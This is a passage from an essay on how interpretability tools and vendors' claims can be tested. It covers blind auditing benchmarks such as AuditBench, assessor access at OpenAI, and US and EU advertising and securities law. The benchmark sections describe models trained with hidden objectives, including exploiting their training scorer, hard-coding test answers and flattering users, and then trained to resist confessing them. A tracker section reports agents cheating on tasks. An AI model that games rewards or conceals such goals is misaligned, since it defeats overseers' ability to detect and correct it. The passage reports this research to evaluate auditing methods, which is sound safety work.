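The match on six groups is less striking because the researchers knew which groups they were looking for and left out 234 of the 257 neurons. Some labels are also loose. The Dallas group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un". The steering results are better evidence, especially those from a test on 50 state-capital questions. In most of them, turning a single "say a capital" neuron up or down could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Unlike the original Dallas example, this result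 is a count over a defined set of questions.

Arora and colleagues also made a comparison missing from Anthropic's methods paper, which hadn't tested its learned features against neurons traced in the same way. Without that baseline, readers couldn't tell how much the substitute network added. On a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, keeping about 200 neurons and setting the rest to their average activity preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. SAE features needed circuits of about the same size. The replication supports the two-step account of the Dallas answer but weakens the case that finding it requires millions of learned features. However, a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

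### Blind tests with planted flaws

A result can be repeatable without being useful. To measure usefulness, researchers can train a hidden flaw into a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Because the organisers know the flaw, they can count misses as well as successes and compare auditors who have a tool with those who don't.

Anthropic's 2025 test, which Amodei cites in his essay, used a model with a hidden objective of exploiting the system that scored its answers during training. Three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and a team can't repeat the test on the same model because it would already know the answer.

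AI agents can start each attempt afresh. In July 2025 Anthropic published *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, in which an agent played the same game and won 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so both win rates may be too high.

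In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the single game with 56 models. They trained 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, into a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They trained in each behaviour in two ways, using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

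| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Does it use the model's internals? | Flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a second AI model | No | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's side of a conversation, also from a second AI model | No | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the model's answers, also from a second AI model | No | 51.6% |
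| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools work entirely from outside the model. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which came from Goodfire, helped little on any type of model. The strongest internal tools were activation oracles, which describe a model's activity in words, and a form of steering meant to draw out confessions. Each of these two did better than plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

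How much the internal tools helped depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For the equivalent models trained on conversations, the tools made almost no difference. In the two groups given the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. The four groups are the same size, so the average effect over the whole benchmark is close to zero. Steering towards honesty accounts for much of this, and the other four tools alone would show an average gain of roughly three points.

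One of the SAE results would make an excellent demo. An agent investigating a model that was sceptical of AI regulation found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, and in 8 of 16 when it also had Goodfire's SAEs. The SAEs showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which the agent followed up until it found the bias. A vendor could truthfully report an eightfold improvement. But the agent found the same bias in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two tools that only prompt the model. The case is also one of 672 combinations of tool and model, and Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model while tuning their tools. A demo would have shown the eight successes without the eight failures, the better tools or the rest of the benchmark.

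Some failures were due to the agent more than the tool. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, the SAEs showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. A stronger agent, or a person, might have followed up on those features.

AuditBench's scoring is lenient because an agent succeeds even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. Every model in it also has a planted flaw, whereas a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. A fairer test would include models without planted flaws and count false alarms.

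*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) uses flawed and clean versions of medical models, and shows how much work proper blinding takes. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could send patient data to a model and receive its predictions, but couldn't open its files. The researchers hid each flaw inside the query tool, then checked that the output for every call, including error messages, had the same form for flawed and clean models. They also kept a record of every call and individually read those that seemed to be attempts to look inside the tool.

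Planted flaws may differ from natural ones in ways that favour interpretability tools. *The Model Organism Lottery* compared versions of the same quirk trained into models by different methods. Even when the models displayed the quirk equally strongly, the tools' success usually varied substantially between the easiest and hardest versions. A vendor that plants its own flaws could therefore choose a training method that makes them easy to detect, perhaps without realising it.

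In August 2026 Anthropic tested its tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour from ordinary transcripts, such as a coding mistake that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. They edited the prompts and sampled 30 new responses to see whether the behaviour changed. An agent predicted the outcome, either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools that read the model's activity. Each tool had helped in earlier tests with planted flaws, but here none made the predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone. The tools usually identified the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

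This result is directly relevant to safety reports, where Anthropic often uses similar tools. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most case studies in those reports don't show what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone. They recommend treating causal claims based on the tools' output as only "suggestive evidence". The tools might still do better on more sophisticated behaviour, such as deliberate concealment, which is harder to check. The researchers also set a good example by publishing 20 randomly selected investigations beside their four hand-picked ones.

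Anthropic staff took part in all four of the company's studies described here, so none is fully independent. But Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, agent and training data, so outsiders can rerun the benchmark to check the ranking or add a vendor's newer tool.

### Who approves, pays and publishes

Under a November 2026 arrangement, Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI and use its own platform to monitor and debug training runs. Nobody has announced a test of whether the platform finds more problems than OpenAI's existing methods, and both companies will have reasons to publicise a success. OpenAI had also explored buying Goodfire. Future customers should therefore treat OpenAI's use of the platform as a reference from a partner.

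The four assessors have made different promises about publication. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says Goodfire will publish "learnings and findings" as the work progresses. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory that will look for signs of models working against their developers, has committed to two reports. Each will cover its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess, which makes it much harder for Apollo to publish only favorable results.

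Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions of confidential information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

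These are substantial restrictions, but Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers will then know roughly what the assessment couldn't cover. An interpretability vendor could easily give its outside checkers the right to publish the same information.

Limits on conversations with staff also weaken outside checks, because employees often know which tests failed and which results went unreported. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages.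 In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over evidence that might embarrass it.

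Review before publication can matter even when it doesn't change the conclusions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. That is sensible for a security hole, which others could exploit, but harder to justify for a misleading claim. Earlier, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing its open model gpt-oss. METR kept its conclusions but removed a comparison of how clearly OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft defined risk thresholds, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. Comparing drafts is one of the few ways an outsider can discover that a company changed a threshold after seeing the results, so anyone checking interpretability claims should negotiate the right to compare them.

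Ownership also creates conflicts of interest. When an investor is also a customer, its purchase is weaker evidence that a product works, because the sale supports the value of the investor's own shares. Anthropic holds a stake in Goodfire, so an Anthropic researcher who tests Goodfire's tools has a conflict whatever the result. A stake doesn't guarantee a favourable result, since Goodfire's SAEs did poorly in AuditBench, which Anthropic staff helped to build. OpenAI's protocol for its assessors includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Interpretability vendors could adopt conflict disclosures immediately by listing which of their investors, customers and assessors are the same organisations.

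### Public trackers and the White House commitments

A check is more informative when it covers several vendors on the same terms. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. No developer could choose only the runs in which its own model behaved well, though Gray Swan chose the scenarios, and a different 25 might change the ranking.

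Cheating is easier to score than interpretability because it is visible in an agent's actions. A comparable tracker for interpretability tools would need models with known flaws, and AuditBench already provides 56. Vendors could tune their tools to these published models, so the organisers would have to keep adding secret ones. They would also have to report both the flaws each tool missed and its false alarms on clean models.

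Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a deadline set by the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before the standards exist. The deadlines implement the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord.

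Goodfire isn't one of the six companies, so the commitments don't cover its product claims. The commitments could still apply to interpretability indirectly. If OpenAI or Anthropic justified releasing a model by citing a scan that found no problems in its internals, an auditor of the company's safety controls could ask how many planted flaws the same scan had missed. Whether any auditor asks will depend on the scope each company agrees with its auditor.

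## What advertising and securities law requires

Unlike the White House commitments, advertising law covers Goodfire's product claims. For decades, it has required US companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they advertise it, and it makes no exception for AI.

### Evidence before the advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States. Its policy statement on advertising substantiation requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim about its product before publishing the claim (FTC, 1984). The rule covers what an advertisement implies as well as what it states, provided the interpretation is reasonable.

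An advertiser that claims a certain level of evidence must have at least that level. The FTC's plain-language guidance gives the example "Two out of three doctors recommend ABC Pain Reliever", which requires a reliable survey. Because the claim is about prevalence, finding two doctors who recommend the product wouldn't support it. For the same reason, showing eight clear neurons wouldn't support the claim that "most of our features are clear".

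If an advertisement doesn't mention a level of evidence, the FTC decides how much is enough by considering six factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

Suppose a vendor labels a feature "attempts to steal data". The FTC would presumably expect more evidence for that label if a bank uses the feature as an alarm than if customers use it only to browse a model. A wrong label lets thefts through in the first case and wastes a few hours of an analyst's time in the second. Cost is a weak excuse for not testing labels, since checking a small random sample is cheap.

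The last factor is harder to apply because interpretability researchers disagree about what counts as good evidence. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that standards for AI performance claims in general are also still developing, but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. Still, researchers have published random baselines for years, so a vendor could hardly argue that no expert expects one.

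A company breaks the law if it has no reasonable basis for a claim when it publishes it, even if the claim later proves true. The FTC may then decide that the case isn't worth bringing, but it won't let a company replace inadequate evidence with entirely new tests. A vendor therefore can't safely publish a claim and wait for a complaint before drawing a random sample.

The rule requires a company to have evidence but not to publish it. A vendor could comply while keeping the results underlying a disclosure form like Quillmark's private, but that would not help a buyer.

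Research papers probably get more latitude than sales pages. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a competitor sued for false advertising over a medical article. A US appeals court ruled that conclusions on a disputed scientific question can't support such a suit if they come from real data and the article describes the data and methods accurately. The case concerned a different statute from the FTC's, but the distinction between research and sales claims is still useful. Cammarata published his 90% estimate with a long note about thresholds, and a vendor that put it on a product page without the note would have a weaker defence.

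### Three cases about AI performance

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as more than 98% accurate on all kinds of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) summarises the FTC's complaint, which alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, whereas customers were submitting marketing copy. On AI-written text that wasn't academic, the model was right about 53% of the time.

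The detector may have worked well on academic essays. If so, the claim failed because it covered a much wider range of text than the model could handle. An interpretability vendor would make the same mistake if it tested labels on English web text and then advertised their accuracy to a bank with Portuguese-speaking customers.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025) dates the final order against Workado to 28 August 2025. The order bars the company from claiming that its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. The proposed order would also have required Workado to publish a description of its evidence within a day of any new claim. This requirement would have helped buyers most, but the FTC didn't list it when it announced the final order.

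The second company, IntelliVision, sold face-recognition software to manufacturers and other businesses. It claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had been trained on millions of faces, had "zero gender or racial bias", and couldn't be fooled by a photo or video. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of those images, and lacked adequate evidence for the other claims. The software wasn't among the hundred best algorithms in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, and its error rates differed substantially by sex and race.

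IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it may make claims about accuracy or bias only if it relies on objective testing by qualified people, using methods that experts generally accept. It must record the number and source of the test images and of the people in them. For five years after it last makes a claim, it must also keep any results that contradict that claim. A careful interpretability team would already keep a similar record of failures. The order includes no fine for the original claims, but once it is final, each violation could cost the company up to $51,744.

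Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later the agency's chairman, discussed the word "bias" in a separate statement in the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). He declined to define the word because its meaning is open to philosophical and political dispute. But IntelliVision had used it without defining it, so in his view the company had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. One of these was that the software made errors at equal rates across groups, which it didn't.

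This may be the most important point in the three cases for interpretability vendors, because "interpretable", "understand" and "explain" are at least as ambiguous as "bias". If a vendor calls a feature interpretable because raters who read its label sorted 32 of 40 passages correctly, it would be safer to define the word that way in the advertisement.

The third case came from the state of Texas and concerned Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI system that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same rate. The Texas attorney general found the figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they may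 have deceived hospitals.

To support a rate that low, a company would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations, by the 3/*n* approximation. At five minutes per output, that would take 25,000 hours.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and, according to Healthcare Dive, stands by its error rate. It paid nothing but signed an assurance of voluntary compliance in September 2024. Holland & Knight (2024) report that Pieces must now make clear and conspicuous disclosures about such metrics. The settlement lasts five years (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*).

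### The FTC's position in 2026

The FTC has withdrawn one AI order since these cases, but its reasons for doing so wouldn't help a vendor that exaggerates. The 2024 order banned Rytr from offering an AI service that generated customer reviews, because subscribers could use it to post fake ones. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* dates the reversal to 22 December and calls it the first under the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which required the agency to review its earlier orders.

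The FTC decided that its complaint hadn't shown a violation, partly because the agency never alleged that anyone had published the reviews. That case concerned what customers might do with a tool, whereas Workado, IntelliVision and Pieces faced action over what they had said about their own tools. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service called Active Listening. The Workado and IntelliVision orders appear to still be in force.

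In July the FTC (2026) also proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems, with comments due by the end of the month. Under the proposal, a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's answers towards undisclosed ideological or other aims. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that hallucinations due to technical limits generally raise less concern, and that a prominent disclosure could reduce a company's risk. "Steering" has a broader meaning here than in interpretability, but the proposal would presumably cover a company that secretly used features to slant answers.

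No regulator appears to have brought a case over an interpretability claim. Outsiders might not know about an investigation, though, because the FTC normally asks companies for their evidence in private. The FTC did act against IntelliVision, whose customers were businesses, so it may also act on claims that interpretability vendors make to other companies.

### Statements to investors

Claims that help to sell shares also fall under securities law. The main US provision, Rule 10b-5, prohibits a company from making untrue statements of material fact, or leaving out material facts when the omission makes its other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule applies to private companies too, so it covers what a startup tells its venture-capital investors. Violating it requires intent or recklessness. However, the Securities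 and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, can also act against carelessness under a related provision.

"AI washing" means exaggerating what a company's AI does. One example is Presto Automation, a Nasdaq-listed restaurant-technology company that sold a system for taking spoken orders at drive-throughs. Presto told investors that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking. In January 2025 the SEC found that the vast majority of orders had needed human help, and that the first units Presto deployed had run on another company's technology. Presto agreed to an order against further violations. It paid no penalty, partly because of its cooperation and poor finances.

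Presto could probably have shown investors a real order that the system handled alone, but they would still have been misled about how orders were usually handled. An interpretability company would take a similar risk if it told investors that its tool explains models automatically while its staff chose and grouped the features by hand.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 about misleading statements, but a half-truth can. The Court compared a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who says only that he had dessert. A startup that shows investors eight clear features as illustrations is probably safe. If it presents them as evidence that its method works and leaves out 400 failures, it is closer to telling a half-truth.

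Stricter rules apply when a company sells shares to the public, as Anthropic filed to do in October 2026. If a registration statement contains a material error when it takes effect, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Stating a claim as an opinion offers only partial protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion can still mislead if it omits important facts about its basis. For example, "We believe our tools would detect most hidden objectives" could mislead if the company omitted that its tools had missed most of them in a blind test.

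Forecasts are also riskier in an initial public offering, because the statutory protection for forward-looking statements doesn't apply there. Courts may still excuse a forecast that comes with specific warnings. Amodei's 2027 goal for interpretability would need such warnings if it appeared in a prospectus.

### The nearest European duties

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from misleading consumers through false statements or important omissions. Interpretability vendors sell mostly to businesses, so a separate directive on misleading and comparative advertising is often more relevant. Both directives let courts or authorities demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. The AI Act adds duties for companies that build or use AI. Developers of general-purpose models have to document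 things such as design choices, training and testing, but they don't have to explain the model's internal features. For high-risk systems, such as those that score people for credit, the Act requires technical documentation and instructions that help users interpret the output. People significantly affected by a decision based on such a system can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation doesn't have to include an attribution graph, and a vendor that advertises its tool as necessary for compliance would need evidence for that claim too.

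### Three sentences a vendor might write

"We found a feature for refund requests" is a testable existence claim, and one well-tested feature can support it. But "for refund requests" reasonably implies that the feature responds to most refund requests and to little else. Top-activating examples can't show that it responds to most refund requests, so the vendor should at least test it on differently worded requests and on similar messages that don't ask for a refund.

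A vendor's claim that "Our platform gives you the deepest understanding of your AI" would probably pass as opinion, or what US lawyers call puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. IntelliVision's claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates was testable because NIST ranks face-recognition software by accuracy, but nobody ranks depth of understanding. The vendor's claim would become testable if the vendor put it above a chart comparing its tool with three competitors.

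*"Our tool shows why the model refused the loan."* This is a testable claim about mechanism and the hardest of the three to support. A reasonable buyer could take it to mean that the factors the tool displays contributed to the refusal, that changing them would have reversed it, or that no other important factor was involved. By Ferguson's reasoning, the vendor needs evidence for all three meanings unless it specifies which one it intends. A false claim can also have serious consequences, because US lenders must give refused applicants the specific main reasons. Even an accurate explanation can conceal another factor, as when Bob told Alice about her income but not her gender.

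The vendor could make a narrower claim. Suppose it tests 200 randomly chosen refusals, and changing the factor the tool identifies reverses 120 of them, while changing a randomly chosen factor reverses 50. It could advertise that changing the identified factor reversed 60% of refusals in its test, compared with 25% for a random factor. This claim is less impressive than "shows why", but the vendor would have evidence for it before the advertisement ran.
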